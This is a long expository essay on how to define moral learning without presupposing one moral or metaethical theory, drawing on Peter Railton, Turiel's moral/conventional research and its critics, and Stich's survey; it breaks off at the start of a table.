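# How to define moral learning without presupposing one theory of morality

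## What it means to learn morality

Moral learning is the process by which experience leads an agent to recognise moral considerations and be guided by them. A moral consideration is a feature of a situation that counts morally for or against an act, such as the pain the act would cause or the promise it would break. Children seem to learn much of this before anyone explains morality to them. Adults keep learning, and some of them come to recognise considerations that everyone around them ignores. Psychologists want to know how moral learning happens, but philosophers first ask what the phrase could mean, because "learning" implies something that "change" and "training" do not.

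In *Moral Learning* (2016), the philosopher Peter Railton calls learning "a success term", meaning that to learn something is to get it right. In an example from McGinn's *Philosophy of Learning*, someone could come to believe that Paris is the capital of England, but nobody could learn it. The same applies to morality. An army can train a recruit to beat prisoners without qualms, and he learns some things in the process, such as how to hurt people and which officers approve. But he cannot learn that beating prisoners is right unless it is right. Psychologists sometimes use the word more loosely, for any change in behaviour caused by regularities in the environment, and in that sense the recruit has also learned his cruelty. But if we use the word that way, we cannot distinguish moral education from moral corruption.

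A correct belief may not be enough for learning. McGinn imagines someone who sees Jones parking a Ford and concludes that Jones owns one. Jones does own a Ford, but a different one. The belief is reasonable but true only by accident, so the observer has not learned that Jones owns a Ford. A person who condemns slavery only because her neighbours do, and who would have defended it just as strongly in another century, somewhat resembles that observer. The resemblance is limited, because people learn most of their geography by trusting others, and trust in a good teacher is not accidental. The difference between moral learning and mere change therefore has to concern both where the learner ends up and how the learner got there.

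### A dilemma about success

A success condition is what must hold for a change in moral outlook to count as learning. The obvious source for one is a normative theory (a theory of which acts, traits or outcomes are right or good), but there are several such theories. Utilitarians judge an act by how much good it does for everyone it affects. Kantians, named after Immanuel Kant, hold that the rightness of an act depends on duties and principles, not on its results. Virtue ethicists ask what a person of good character would do.

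Suppose a boy begins telling kind lies to his grandmother. A utilitarian researcher may record progress. A Kantian may record a lapse, since on Kant's view lying can be wrong whether or not it harms anyone (Barrett, 2026, *Morality*). A virtue ethicist will want to know whether the boy is being considerate or just cowardly. If one of them defines moral learning by their own theory, the other two have no reason to accept the results.

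The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* describes an argument G. E. Moore made at the start of the twentieth century that helps show what has gone wrong. A person can grant that something is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Similarly, one can grant that the boy's choices now make people happier and still ask whether he has learned anything about morality. Moore went further and concluded that goodness cannot be any natural property, such as pleasantness. Many philosophers reject that step, but the question about the boy still makes sense, and a definition of learning that rules it out presupposes a particular theory of morality.

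The other obvious source of a success condition is the community. In Barrett's summary, Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, treated morality as the enactment of a society's rules. On that view, a child learns morality by coming to follow them. This is neutral between utilitarians and Kantians, but it removes the difference between learning and socialisation, which is taking on the norms of one's group whether or not they are justified. It implies that a child in a slave-holding town who grows comfortable with slavery has learned well, and that a neighbour who turns against it has unlearned something. Railton pressed the point in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020). He observed that average moral opinion today differs greatly from that of two or three hundred years ago, and that people think it has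 improved in some ways and could improve further. They could not think so if average opinion were the standard.

One could define moral learning without requiring success. Barrett distinguishes a normative sense of "morality", what actually is good or bad, from a descriptive sense, what people judge to be good or bad, and cognitive science has mostly kept to the second. This is a respectable way to do psychology, and it lets researchers chart how outlooks change. But it gives them no grounds for calling any of the changes an improvement, and the word "learning" was attractive because it implied that improvement was possible.

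To avoid presupposing one moral theory, Railton suggests looking for features of moral evaluation that rival theories share, such as impartiality and a concern with harm, and studying how people come to think and act in ways that have those features. He compares this to science. Someone can study how children or laboratories learn about the physical world without first settling which physical theory is true, because competing scientists recognise common standards of inquiry. The main question is whether morality has enough common standards for the same approach to work.

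### Two kinds of neutrality

A definition of moral learning might avoid presupposing one theory of morality in two senses. It might be neutral between normative theories, which disagree about what is right, or between metaethical theories, which disagree about what rightness is, what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true, and how anyone could know. According to an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can disagree about normative theory while agreeing about the status of morality itself, and vice versa. For example, two utilitarians can agree on every practical question while one thinks moral claims report facts and the other thinks they express attitudes.

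The main metaethical positions, roughly stated, are these:

- Realists hold that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Some realists, the naturalists, identify them with natural facts, for instance facts about happiness; non-naturalists take them to be something further.
- Constructivists, on the broad definition in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, hold that facts about what we believe, desire or choose determine which judgements about what we ought to do are correct.
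- Expressivists hold that to call an act wrong is to express an attitude towards it, such as disapproval, and not to describe it.
- Relativists hold that whether an act is wrong depends on a standard, and that the standard varies between communities or individuals.
- Error theorists hold that there are no moral truths at all.
- Pragmatists treat ethics as a way for people to solve the problems of living together, and judge moral ideas by how well they serve.

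The two kinds of neutrality are easy to confuse, and Railton comes close to confusing them in the Future of Life Institute interview. He claims that his starting points are neutral ground for a wide range of metaethical views. Asked why, he begins with features that Kantians and utilitarians both accept, such as giving equal weight to everyone affected and treating similar cases alike. That agreement is evidence of neutrality between normative theories, but it cannot establish neutrality between metaethical views. Railton then notices this gap himself and adds a separate argument that does bear on metaethics. A pragmatist can accept the same features as conditions on a good solution to human problems, and a rationalist can accept them as truths that reason discovers without experience.

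The two levels are not completely separate, because some metaethical views bring normative commitments with them, as Schroeder (2015) shows in *Normative Ethics and Metaethics*. The simplest error theory holds that nothing is morally required. Most ambitious normative theories have the form "an act is wrong just in case it has feature F", where some acts do have F. If nothing is required, then nothing is wrong, and every theory of that form is false. Relativism about meaning has a similar effect, though less directly. If a theory specifies, for any setting, the conditions under which "stealing is wrong" expresses a truth there, and we know which setting we are in, it follows that stealing is wrong just in case those conditions hold. That is a claim within normative ethics. Traditional expressivism does not bring such commitments, because explaining that people use "wrong" to condemn things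 does not itself condemn anything.

The definition therefore cannot be neutral towards the view that there is nothing to get right in morality, and Railton says as much when he leaves the sceptic out of his claim of common ground. The definition can still aim to be neutral among the remaining views, but this needs a separate argument for each one.

### Can experience teach anything moral?

An older obstacle comes from David Hume, who observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1738) that no one can derive an "ought" from an "is". Scholars still argue over what he meant, but on the usual reading, no collection of plain facts entails an evaluation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fact that someone is in pain does not entail that something bad is happening unless one also assumes that pain is bad, and that assumption is not itself a plain fact. If experience supplies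 only plain facts, it is hard to see how any amount of it could teach a person that cruelty is wrong.

Railton also points out that Hume thought causal belief was in much the same position. People observe particular, fleeting events, such as one ball striking another and the second ball moving. From these they form general beliefs that cover cases nobody has observed, including what would have happened had the first ball missed. No number of observed collisions entails such a belief. Moral beliefs go beyond the evidence in the same way. For example, a person sees one child humiliate another and comes to think that humiliating people is wrong, in other places and at other times too.

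Earlier philosophers' appeal to innate ideas does not fill the gap, because an innate idea can be false, and even a true innate rule must be applied to messy particular cases. A second rule for applying the first would need a third, and so on. Hume's answer was that the mind projects patterns it has met onto new cases, then learns from success and failure how far to trust them. In morality, he gave a special role to sympathy, by which we simulate what it is like to be in someone else's position. Sympathy gives another person's suffering some of the force of our own, and through it we come to approve or disapprove of actions and characters according to how they tend to affect people in general.

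The comparison removes one objection. If going beyond the evidence disqualified a belief, we would lose causal knowledge too, and hardly anyone is willing to give that up. However, the comparison does not close the gap between "is" and "ought". When a causal expectation is wrong, the ball fails to move, but it is much less clear what happens when a moral expectation is wrong. Sympathy may reveal that an act hurt someone more than the agent expected, but a sceptic will reply that this is just another fact about pain. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Railton answers that nobody can prove from nothing that we have knowledge of the physical world either, since any proof would presuppose some. We can instead examine our practices of criticism and see whether they help us solve the problems we bring to them. That seems a fair reply to someone who doubts moral knowledge in particular while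 trusting the ordinary kind. It will not persuade someone who thinks the two differ precisely because moral expectations lack a test like the ball's movement.

### The vocabulary of learning

Learning theory contains a modern descendant of Hume's idea that the mind projects first and corrects itself afterwards. The study of moral learning relies on a few terms from this theory.

A prior is what a learner expects before the evidence comes in. Infants could not learn from adults at all if they did not begin by trusting them somewhat, and Railton cites evidence that in the first three years children want more evidence before they attribute a bad trait to an adult than a good one. A prediction error is the gap between what the learner expected and what happened. Many theories of learning use it in a simple rule:

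new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (outcome − old expectation)

Say a girl expects her uncle to keep his promises, and her confidence is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. He breaks one, so the outcome is 0 and the error is −0.8. With a learning rate of 0.25, her confidence drops to 0.6. A second broken promise lowers it to 0.45, a smaller drop because she is less surprised.

A reward is an outcome that the learner values. Food is the standard example, but according to Railton the brain's error signals also track money and other people's trustworthiness. A reward in this sense need not be morally good. A bully's reward may be his friends' laughter, and a learner who repeats whatever has been rewarded can end up like the recruit who beats prisoners.

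A model is an internal representation of what leads to what, which the learner can consult before acting. Rats, for example, have such models. When a rat reaches a fork in a maze it has explored, activity in its neural map of the maze briefly runs ahead down each path, and while the rat rests, the activity may trace short cuts it has never taken. Railton calls a model causal/evaluative when it also represents how good or bad the results would be for those they affect, and he thinks that moral understanding grows out of such models. Generalisation is the extension of what one has learned to new cases, as when the rat's neural map traces an untried short cut, or when a child who has seen one playmate cry after a shove expects a stranger to mind being shoved.

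### How the research began

Psychologists had studied children's moral development for decades without framing it in these terms. Jean Piaget argued in 1932 that children begin by obeying authority and move towards a morality of their own. Lawrence Kohlberg developed this into a sequence of stages. In Barrett's outline, children first respond to reward and punishment, then follow rules that others impose, and finally reason about morality for themselves. Calling the last stage the most mature assumes a view about what morality demands, so such theories risked the first horn of the dilemma. Kohlberg also measured progress by conscious reasoning. According to Lacewing, psychologists moved away from his approach as evidence grew that people make many decisions without reasoning consciously.

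Social learning theorists emphasised how much people learn from watching others, without direct reward or punishment. Railton keeps that idea. But watching others can transmit cruelty as readily as kindness, and an account based on it alone leads towards the second horn of the dilemma. He reports that use of the phrases "moral development" and "social learning" rose steeply in Google's index of books between 1960 and 1980, while a search for "moral learning" found nothing. He thinks the new phrase adds the idea of a learner who relies on general-purpose processes throughout life and can form moral concepts that nobody has taught.

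In May 2015 psychologists and philosophers met in Ann Arbor for a *Workshop on Moral Learning* (2015). Railton's talk was called "Why Learning? Why Moral?", and the psychologist Fiery Cushman asked how a reinforcement learning model of morality could possibly be right. Two years later they and the philosopher Victor Kumar edited a special issue of the journal *Cognition*. Their introduction, *Moral Learning* (2017), argues that fifteen years of research into the mechanisms of moral judgement had overshadowed the question of how people learn them, and that methods from other fields, such as Bayesian inference and reinforcement learning, could now help. It also allows that moral learning sometimes involves specialised cognitive systems, which is in slight tension with Railton's emphasis on general-purpose ones. A chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of Moral Epistemology*, also called *Moral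 Learning* (2018), sorts the proposals into habit learning, the attunement of emotion and statistical learning, and argues that each has serious limits as an explanation of moral judgement.

A framework on Railton's lines has to begin with the shared criteria, and then set out what each metaethical theory would count as success in meeting them. Only after that can it explain how a learner models other agents and comes to care about them, learns the value of actions from their outcomes, infers rules from examples, and recognises a moral consideration in a case unlike any it has met. It then has to explain how learners correct errors, including errors that a whole community shares, and extend the account to artificial agents.

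## Six features that rival moral theories share

Utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists reach different verdicts, yet they can argue with one another. If someone condemns a lie, a utilitarian will ask whom it hurt and a Kantian will ask whether everyone could act that way, and each can see why the other's question matters. Railton thinks they can argue because they share standards for what makes a question moral and what can count as a reason, and he lists six of these standards.

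1. Impartiality. Moral judgement has to correct for the perspective and interests of the person or group that makes it. "It was all right because I gained from it" is not a moral defence, and neither is "the victims were not our people".
2. Generality. The grounds for a judgement must cover every case of the same kind. If it was wrong for Anna to read her brother's diary, something about the situation made it wrong, and that would count equally against anyone else in her place.
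3. Consistency, or more broadly coherence. A person must treat like cases alike, and her judgements must fit together. This adds something to generality, because someone can hold perfectly general principles that contradict each other.
4. Independence of special authority. The grounds must be ones that other people could in principle share and examine. This excludes "because I say so", and also any insight that only one person or sect can have.
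5. Guidance of thought and action. People in a moral dispute are trying to settle what to think and do. Someone who concludes that he ought to repay a loan, and regards this as irrelevant to whether he pays, has missed the point of the question.
6. Non-instrumental concern with harm and benefit. The good or ill that an act does to those it affects, or might affect, counts in its own right. A shopkeeper lacks this concern if he avoids poisoning his customers only because dead customers buy nothing. Harm and benefit need not be the only things that count.

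Railton words the criterion about authority in two ways. He first applies it to justification, where nobody may defend a position by appealing to a special authority. Later, when discussing children, he requires independence from "authority or convention", so that a moral rule binds people whatever a teacher or a custom permits. Someone could satisfy one version and not the other. For example, a hermit might hold that cruelty is wrong whatever anybody commands but claim to know this from a private vision, which would satisfy only the second version.

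Every feature on the list except the concern with harm and benefit also applies to science. A chemist cannot defend a result by saying that it suits her laboratory, that it holds only when she runs the experiment, or that a famous professor vouches for it. Chemists also expect the outcome of a dispute to change what they believe and which methods they use. But harm plays a different role in science than in morality. If a trial drug starts killing patients, researchers will stop the trial, because the deaths bear directly on whether it is right to continue. The deaths are still no evidence against the hypothesis that the drug shrinks tumours.

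In both science and ethics, people can share standards and still get the answer wrong. In the eighteenth century, some chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston and others by oxygen. The phlogiston chemists were wrong, although many were good scientists. Similarly, a utilitarian and a Kantian can meet all six criteria and still disagree about a case, and on most views at least one of them is mistaken. The criteria therefore identify a disciplined way of looking for moral answers, but following it does not guarantee finding the right ones.

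### What each theorist can accept

Utilitarians can accept the six features most easily. They count everyone's good equally, apply one principle to every act, and don't defer to authority about what is right. They decide what to do by calculating consequences. They agree that harm and benefit matter in their own right, and add that nothing else does.

Kantians arrive at the same features by different reasoning. Kant's test is whether a person could will the principle behind her act as a law for everyone, which makes generality and consistency central. The law binds her as it binds others, so she cannot make an exception in her own favour, and she can work it out by reason without deferring to an authority. It also applies to her whatever she wants. Kantians do not judge acts by adding up harms and benefits, but, as Railton notes, theories based on duty typically include duties not to harm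 people and to help those in need.

Virtue ethicists can accept the concern with harm and benefit, since they usually connect virtue with human flourishing and regard generosity as a virtue. They can also accept guidance, because a trait that never affected what a person felt or did would not be a virtue. If they take a wise person as their model, they can say that she recognises good reasons rather than creating them. Generality is harder for them to accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022), Annette Baier argued that no system of rules can capture morality, and many early virtue ethicists agreed. They can still hold that two situations alike in every relevant respect call for the same response, even if nobody can write the rule down. They can accept consistency in a similar way. Impartiality is even harder to accept, because they think a good parent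 or friend favours their own children or friends.

All three theories are therefore compatible with the list, but some items mean different things under different theories. Some of the agreement depends on this loose wording.

### Hands and pencils

Railton illustrates the criteria with an example in the Future of Life Institute interview. A substitute teacher tells a class of three- or four-year-olds that in her classroom they must raise a hand before speaking, and they start doing so. If she instead tells them that anyone who wants to speak must jab the child next to them with a pencil point, Railton says they will refuse. Asked why, they will say that it would hurt the other child, rather than "that's not the way we do it".

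Raising a hand to speak is this teacher's rule for her classroom. Another teacher could drop it, and the school next door may never have had it. The children accept her authority to make such a rule and need no further reason to follow it.

Jabbing differs on all six features. A girl who refuses to jab her neighbour is responding to pain that she would not feel herself, so her objection does not depend on her own position. Her reason is general, since being jabbed with a pencil hurts children in other classrooms too. If she is consistent, she will also refuse an order to pinch, and she will not jab the boy she dislikes while sparing her friend. The teacher's permission does not remove her objection, even though she accepts the teacher's authority over raising hands. She acts on her judgement even though the teacher may send her out of the room or write to her parents. Finally, she cares about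 the harm itself and does not mention getting into trouble.

Most classrooms are less clear-cut than this example. Once a class has a hand-raising rule, a boy who shouts out may take another child's turn, which is unfair to her. The rule is still conventional, because the unfairness depends on an arrangement the class could change, whereas a pencil point hurts whatever the rules are. A child's refusal alone would also prove little, because she might only be following her regular teacher's earlier rule. We need to know her reasons, and whether she would give the same answer if the rules were different.

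### Earlier attempts to mark off the moral

Philosophers wrote a great deal about the boundaries of morality between the 1950s and the 1980s, and *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality* (Stich, 2019) reviews the results. It begins with William Frankena's distinction between two senses of "moral". The word can mean the opposite of "immoral" or the opposite of "non-moral", as when we ask whether a rule belongs to morality or to etiquette. The philosophers in this debate were concerned with the second sense, in which a judgement can be moral and still be mistaken.

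R. M. Hare defended an account based on form alone, with no limit on what a moral rule could be about. The rule must be universalisable, meaning that it contains no names or descriptions tied to particular individuals. A rule for "people who have four left-handed grandparents" would pass, because it applies to anyone who fits. A moral judgement must also be prescriptive, so anyone who accepts that one ought to do something is committed to doing it when the occasion arises.

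Philippa Foot thought there had to be a limit to what could count as a moral view. In "Moral Beliefs" (1958) she argued that nobody could intelligibly call it a good action to clasp one's hands three times in an hour, unless some special background connected it with a recognisable human good. Kurt Baier, in *The Moral Point of View* (1958), went further and required moral rules to be for the good of everyone alike. Frankena required only that a morality consider how acts affect at least some other people, from those people's own point of view. His condition excludes pure egoism but allows what he called "Nazi ethics", which told people to consider the effects of their actions on fellow Germans.

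Railton's list combines these proposals. Generality and guidance resemble Hare's conditions, and the concern with harm and benefit is the kind of limit on content that Foot wanted. Impartiality, which is close to Baier's requirement, excludes the Nazi code that Frankena's condition allowed. But Stich reports that none of the formal conditions came close to being generally accepted, and that the limits on content were even more controversial. Railton's claim that rival theorists share these criteria is therefore more open to dispute than it looks.

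In his favour, most of the earlier philosophers wanted necessary and sufficient conditions, and people can share a rough idea of a subject without being able to state them. The earlier debate also mixed two projects. Hare wanted to describe how people use the word "moral", while Frankena wanted to propose how they should use it, and there was no reason to expect the two projects to produce the same definition.

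### How children sort rules

The psychologist Elliot Turiel tested some of these ideas on children. His teacher Kohlberg had thought that for young children "wrong" means little more than "likely to bring punishment". Turiel suspected that young children already distinguish morality from convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the test he devised in the 1970s.

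A researcher tells a child a short story in which one pupil pushes another off a swing, or a pupil comes to school in pyjamas. The child says whether the act was wrong, and why. The researcher then asks whether it would still be wrong if the school had no rule against it, or if it happened in another place or at another time. Turiel classes the judgement as moral if the child says the act would be wrong in every case, and as conventional if the child says its wrongness depends on the local rule. He expects children to explain moral judgements by harm, justice or rights, and conventional ones by custom, order or the risk of punishment.

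Over the next ten years, he and his colleagues, including Larry Nucci and Judith Smetana, ran many studies of this kind, and the great majority of the results fitted his prediction. By age four, most children judged hitting and stealing differently from chewing gum in class or calling a teacher by her first name.

Children also distinguish moral from conventional misdeeds when they have just seen them. For *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children* (1976), Nucci and Turiel sent pairs of researchers to ten Californian preschools with pupils aged three to five. One researcher recorded each misdeed, and the other interviewed a child who had watched it. A judge who did not know the hypothesis then sorted the misdeeds into moral and conventional. The preliminary results covered 98 events at four schools. Children were interviewed about 46 of these, and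 the judge's classification matched the child's in 43. The full report, *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children* (1978), puts the agreement at 83 per cent.

The 1976 paper also suggests what the children were learning from. They could not have relied on how angry adults became, because adults reacted about as strongly to broken conventions as to moral offences, with average intensity scores of 1.45 and 1.42. One teacher made a boy scrub off his crayon marks with scouring powder and called what he had done "ridiculous". The two kinds of event differed in who responded and what they talked about. Only adults responded to 46 of the 50 broken conventions, mostly with commands and requests. A child, usually the victim, responded in 82.5 per cent of the moral events. The victim might cry, hit back or complain of being hurt. In the full report, adults and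 children responded to moral offences equally often, so the early figures probably overstated the role of other children.

The distinction seems to develop during the third and fourth years. According to *Studies of the Moral–Conventional Distinction* (2011), children draw it in a rudimentary form in the third year, firmly for familiar events by the age of four, and later for events they have never experienced. *The codevelopment of moral and conventional normative stances* follows children from two and a half to three and a half and describes a growing separation between the two kinds of norm. In *Reciprocal Associations Between Young Children's Developing Moral Judgments and Theory of Mind*, Smetana, Jambon and colleagues (2012) tested 70 middle-class American children, aged two and a half to four, three times over a year. Children who more firmly judged moral offences wrong regardless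 of what an authority said understood other people's minds better six months later.

In contrast to some other studies, *Pre and Elementary-School Children's Conceptions of Moral and Conventional Rules* reports no clear distinction between the moral and the conventional in the responses of 72 public-school children, who heard two stories of each kind.

Railton takes this research as good evidence that children learn the distinction spontaneously. He points out that few parents would reward a child for noticing that morality differs from what the adults in charge demand. That seems right, but the research supports only part of his list. Turiel's questions cover generality, independence of authority, and harm, but not impartiality or consistency. A child who says that pushing is wrong everywhere may still excuse her best friend for it.

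Railton also says that children treat moral offences as more serious than conventional ones. This goes further than Turiel, whose own subjects thought it worse for a boy to wear a dress to school than to steal an eraser. Differences in seriousness may explain some of the evidence that children distinguish the two kinds of offence. In a 2002 conference paper, Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker reported that children stopped distinguishing them once the researchers matched them for seriousness.

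### Offences without victims

If the distinction is a natural product of learning, people in other cultures should draw it too, but some anthropologists doubted that they did. In 1987 Richard Shweder and colleagues compared orthodox Hindus living around a temple in Bhubaneswar, India, with Americans from a middle-class neighbourhood of Chicago. Both groups thought it morally wrong to kick a sleeping dog. But the Hindus also thought it morally wrong for a son to have a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, or for a widow to eat fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either.

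Turiel and two colleagues replied that the Hindus did see harm in these acts. The Hindus believed that the son's meal would deprive his father's soul of salvation, and that eating fish would arouse the widow's sexual appetite, so that she might offend her husband's spirit. On this reading, the Hindus and the Americans agreed that harming people is wrong but disagreed about what harms them.

Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias then looked for acts that people condemn even when they think nobody was hurt. In their 1993 study, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it, and a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it for dinner. The researchers asked people in Philadelphia and in the Brazilian cities of Porto Alegre and Recife whether anyone was hurt. Participants in Recife were the most likely to treat such acts as moral offences, and those in Philadelphia the least. Social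 class made a much bigger difference than city, and poorer participants were more likely to moralise in all three cities.

Critics objected to the questions Haidt's team used. The team asked whether someone should stop or punish the person, and whether the custom would be wrong in a country where people often follow it. Turiel's school does not use punishment as a test, because people punish broken conventions too. The team also did not ask Turiel's question about authority, although later summaries, including Stich's, say that the poorer participants judged the acts wrong independently of authority.

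Edward Royzman and colleagues have defended the link with harm in two ways. The philosopher Shaun Nichols had found that people treat a disgusting breach of manners, such as spitting in one's water glass at dinner, much like a moral offence, even if the host allows it. He concluded that strong emotion gives a rule its moral standing. When Royzman's team repeated the experiment in 2009 and asked whether the spitting affected anyone badly, 71 per cent said that it did, and those people were more likely to condemn it whether or not the host allowed it. In 2014 the team found that people who score low on a test of reflective thinking are more likely to condemn wearing pyjamas to work, even in a culture that has agreed to allow it. They suggested that Haidt's class differences reflect difficulty with hypothetical questions rather than different values, but they did not test this on richer and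 poorer participants.

More recent evidence favours Haidt. In studies published in 2016 and 2020, Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues asked participants about harm and also used questions close to Turiel's own. Participants still gave the moral pattern of answers about many acts they called harmless, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. A defender of the harm theory can widen "harm" to include whatever people perceive as harmful. Giner-Sorolla, Myers and Rottman (2023), in *Moral Content is Varied, And Premature Definitions Should Not Constrain It*, observe that harm then depends on who is judging. This saves the theory, but "they see harm in it" then means little more than that they think something bad has happened.

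These findings challenge Turiel's definition of morality more than Railton's list. Turiel confined the moral domain to harm, justice and rights. Railton requires only that harm and benefit bear directly on moral judgement, and the Hindus Shweder studied clearly agreed, since they condemned the man who kicked the dog.

### Harms that authorities permit

Even if some moral offences have no victims, people might still judge harmful acts to be wrong everywhere, whatever the authorities say. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) noticed that researchers had tested this almost entirely with playground offences, even in studies of imprisoned murderers. They asked 1,635 people online about examples from adult life. Each participant read two versions of one scenario and said whether the act was OK in each. In six of the nine scenarios, the versions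 differed in whether an authority permitted the act.

| Harmful act | Said it was OK when permitted | Said it was OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing military trainees | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Hair-pulling | 14% | 4% |

Permission clearly made a difference, but in four of the six cases most people condemned the act even when an authority allowed it. The comparison also mixes two possible wrongs, because a teacher who spanks a child when the law forbids it both hurts the child and breaks the law. Someone who saw nothing wrong with spanking but thought teachers should obey the law would give the same answers that seem to show that whether harm is wrong depends on authority.

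Other scenarios varied the time and place. Participants were much more willing to accept the whipping of a drunken sailor 300 years ago than in 2004. The difference was far smaller for slavery, which 11 per cent accepted in ancient Greece and Rome and 7 per cent accepted in the American South. Nearly nine in ten extended their condemnation of slavery to the ancient world, though Stich later cites this result as evidence that people do not. For most of the scenarios, answers also depended on which version people read first, and the researchers could not explain why.

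In 2009 Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza ran a modified version of the study and asked people to explain their answers. They concluded that people do condemn harm regardless of authority and place when they also see it as unjust or a violation of rights. Stich and his colleagues disputed this. Victor Kumar replied differently, arguing that the features of moral judgement only tend to occur together, so exceptions do not refute the pattern. Stich, who took part in the 2007 study and admits that he is "hardly an impartial observer", thinks the critics have had little success.

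He also worked on the broadest test so far, which Daniel Fessler and colleagues published in 2015. They asked people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies about offences such as theft, wife-beating, cheating in the market and rape. In all seven, people judged the acts less bad if they had happened long ago or far away. In four, people also judged them less bad if an authority figure approved, and the other three showed a similar but statistically unreliable trend. Piazza and Sousa replied in 2016 that moral judgements are not parochial when injustice is involved, and Fessler's team answered that the two had misunderstood its claim.

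The finding has a milder interpretation. An act can be less bad and still be wrong, and people may blame a distant offender less because they suppose he knew no better. Still, these adults applied their standards less evenly than Turiel's four-year-olds seemed to. This counts against the claim that everyone naturally sorts norms by Railton's criteria, but it does not show that the criteria are the wrong standards, just as common mistakes about probability do not show that scientists should stop using it.

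### Family, God and purity

Duties to family seem to conflict with impartiality. Most people admire a mother who spends her savings on her daughter's operation, even when the same money would have saved several strangers. Virtue ethicists say that a truly impartial mother would be a very bad one. Marcia Baron answers that critics confuse impartiality in deciding what to do with impartiality in the principles that justify the decision. On her view, a mother may favor her daughter if an impartial principle justifies it, such as one that lets every parent put their own children first. Some utilitarians add that the world contains more good when parents do this than when they try to love everyone equally.

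Whether this saves the criterion depends on which of Railton's formulations we use. In the interview he describes impartiality as giving "equal weight to all those affected", which a virtue ethicist can reasonably refuse to do. In his article impartiality is a feature of how people inquire and justify, and the mother meets that standard if she allows other parents the same freedom. But this weaker version excludes very little by itself. An official who hires his cousins can grant that every official may do the same. To object, we have to mention the better candidates he passed over and the public he served badly, so our objection rests largely on the concern with harm.

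A believer who holds that murder is wrong only because God forbids it seems to break the rule against special authority. Railton replies that power and knowledge do not make a being's commands moral, since a malevolent being could have both. The commands would have to come from a good God, and that requires an idea of goodness that does not depend on the commands. This argument is old and forceful, though some theists reply that goodness is part of God's nature, and so is neither a product of his commands nor independent of him. The rule still allows most religious ethics. A believer satisfies it if she can also give her neighbours reasons they can examine, such as what murder does to its victim. Someone who offers only a private revelation does not satisfy it, even if the revelation is true. The rule therefore implies that this person does not have a morality, which would surprise many devout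 people.

Purity norms raise a similar difficulty. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues describe a radical in twentieth-century Spain who refuses to take off his hat as the Eucharist passes in a procession. To the believers watching, he has committed a moral offence. In 1991, Turiel himself found that many American students judged incest wrong everywhere, regardless of the law, but appealed to religion or what is natural instead of harm. He chose not to call these judgements moral.

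Railton avoids that choice by applying his criteria to whole ways of thinking and regulating conduct, not to one judgement at a time. The Spanish believers also cared about cruelty and theft, so their outlook can count as a morality that includes purity norms. Only an outlook concerned with nothing but purity would fail. But this creates a problem for the study of learning. If a child in that crowd comes to feel that the hat is an outrage, we cannot tell from the list whether she has learned something moral or merely taken on the customs of her town.

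### A profile or a definition?

The list excludes egoism, codes that limit moral concern to one nation, and ethics based on revelation alone. It does not take sides among utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists, which is the neutrality Railton claims for it. But people outside philosophy departments also disagree about what morality is. Stich cites a study in which Mormon, Muslim, Hindu, Jewish and secular Americans differed strikingly over which judgements counted as moral judgements. He asks why one group's concept of morality should decide the matter if "we" do not share one.

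Some psychologists don't try to settle on one definition of morality. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Moral Development* notes that most definitions include welfare, rights, justice and fairness, and that people also care about authority, loyalty and purity, whether or not researchers call those concerns moral. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues accept that different projects can use different definitions. If they had to choose one, they would count an act as more moral when it serves a higher level of social organisation over a lower one, such as the nation over the family. That may be a good way to organise research, but it would fail as an account of moral learning, because it would count a soldier who betrays his brother to a murderous state as having made moral progress.

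Railton replies that he never meant the criteria as a definition, and that people may meet them only approximately. An outlook can be moral without fully meeting every criterion, just as a discipline can be a science without laboratories. Many of the counterexamples therefore complicate his account without refuting it. Stich argues that Kumar needs evidence that the features of moral judgement usually occur together, because Kumar claims they form a natural cluster. Railton doesn't need that evidence. He only has to show that the features matter to people who think seriously about morality and that learners can acquire them.

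A loose profile is enough to judge the clear cases. The recruit who learns to beat prisoners without qualms becomes less impartial and less concerned with harm, and gains nothing on the other criteria, so his change is not moral learning. A harder case is a woman who leaves her village for the city, comes to care about distant strangers, and stops visiting her sick father. She has become more impartial but less responsive to a harm in front of her. To say whether she has learned more than she has lost, we would have to decide how much each criterion matters, and a utilitarian and a virtue ethicist would weigh them differently.

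## What counts as success under each metaethical theory

Utilitarians and virtue ethicists would disagree about how much the woman who left her village had learned, and metaethicists disagree about what would make either of them right. Railton's claim of common ground covers Kantians, constructivists and pragmatists such as John Dewey, as well as realists like himself. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he supports it by pointing out that any theory short of scepticism has to make sense of the way people distinguish morality from etiquette, law and self-interest. But philosophers who explain the same practice can still disagree about when someone gets something right in it. Railton writes in his article on moral learning that learning requires "some notion of representational success", and expressivists doubt that moral judgements represent anything.

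When Railton was growing up, people who became known as gay could lose their social standing, and heterosexual people believed all kinds of things about them. In the 1990s many gay people came out, and heterosexual people found that they already knew and admired some of them. Railton says in the interview that they had been working from "a bad dataset". Suppose one of these heterosexual people, Martin, gives up his belief that homosexuality is wrong. He has learned some plain facts, for instance that the colleague he most respects is gay. Metaethicists can all agree on that, but they disagree about whether he has also learned something moral, and about what would make the lesson correct.

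| Theory | A moral lesson is correct if | What would show an error | What fits Railton's framework badly |
|---|---|---|---|
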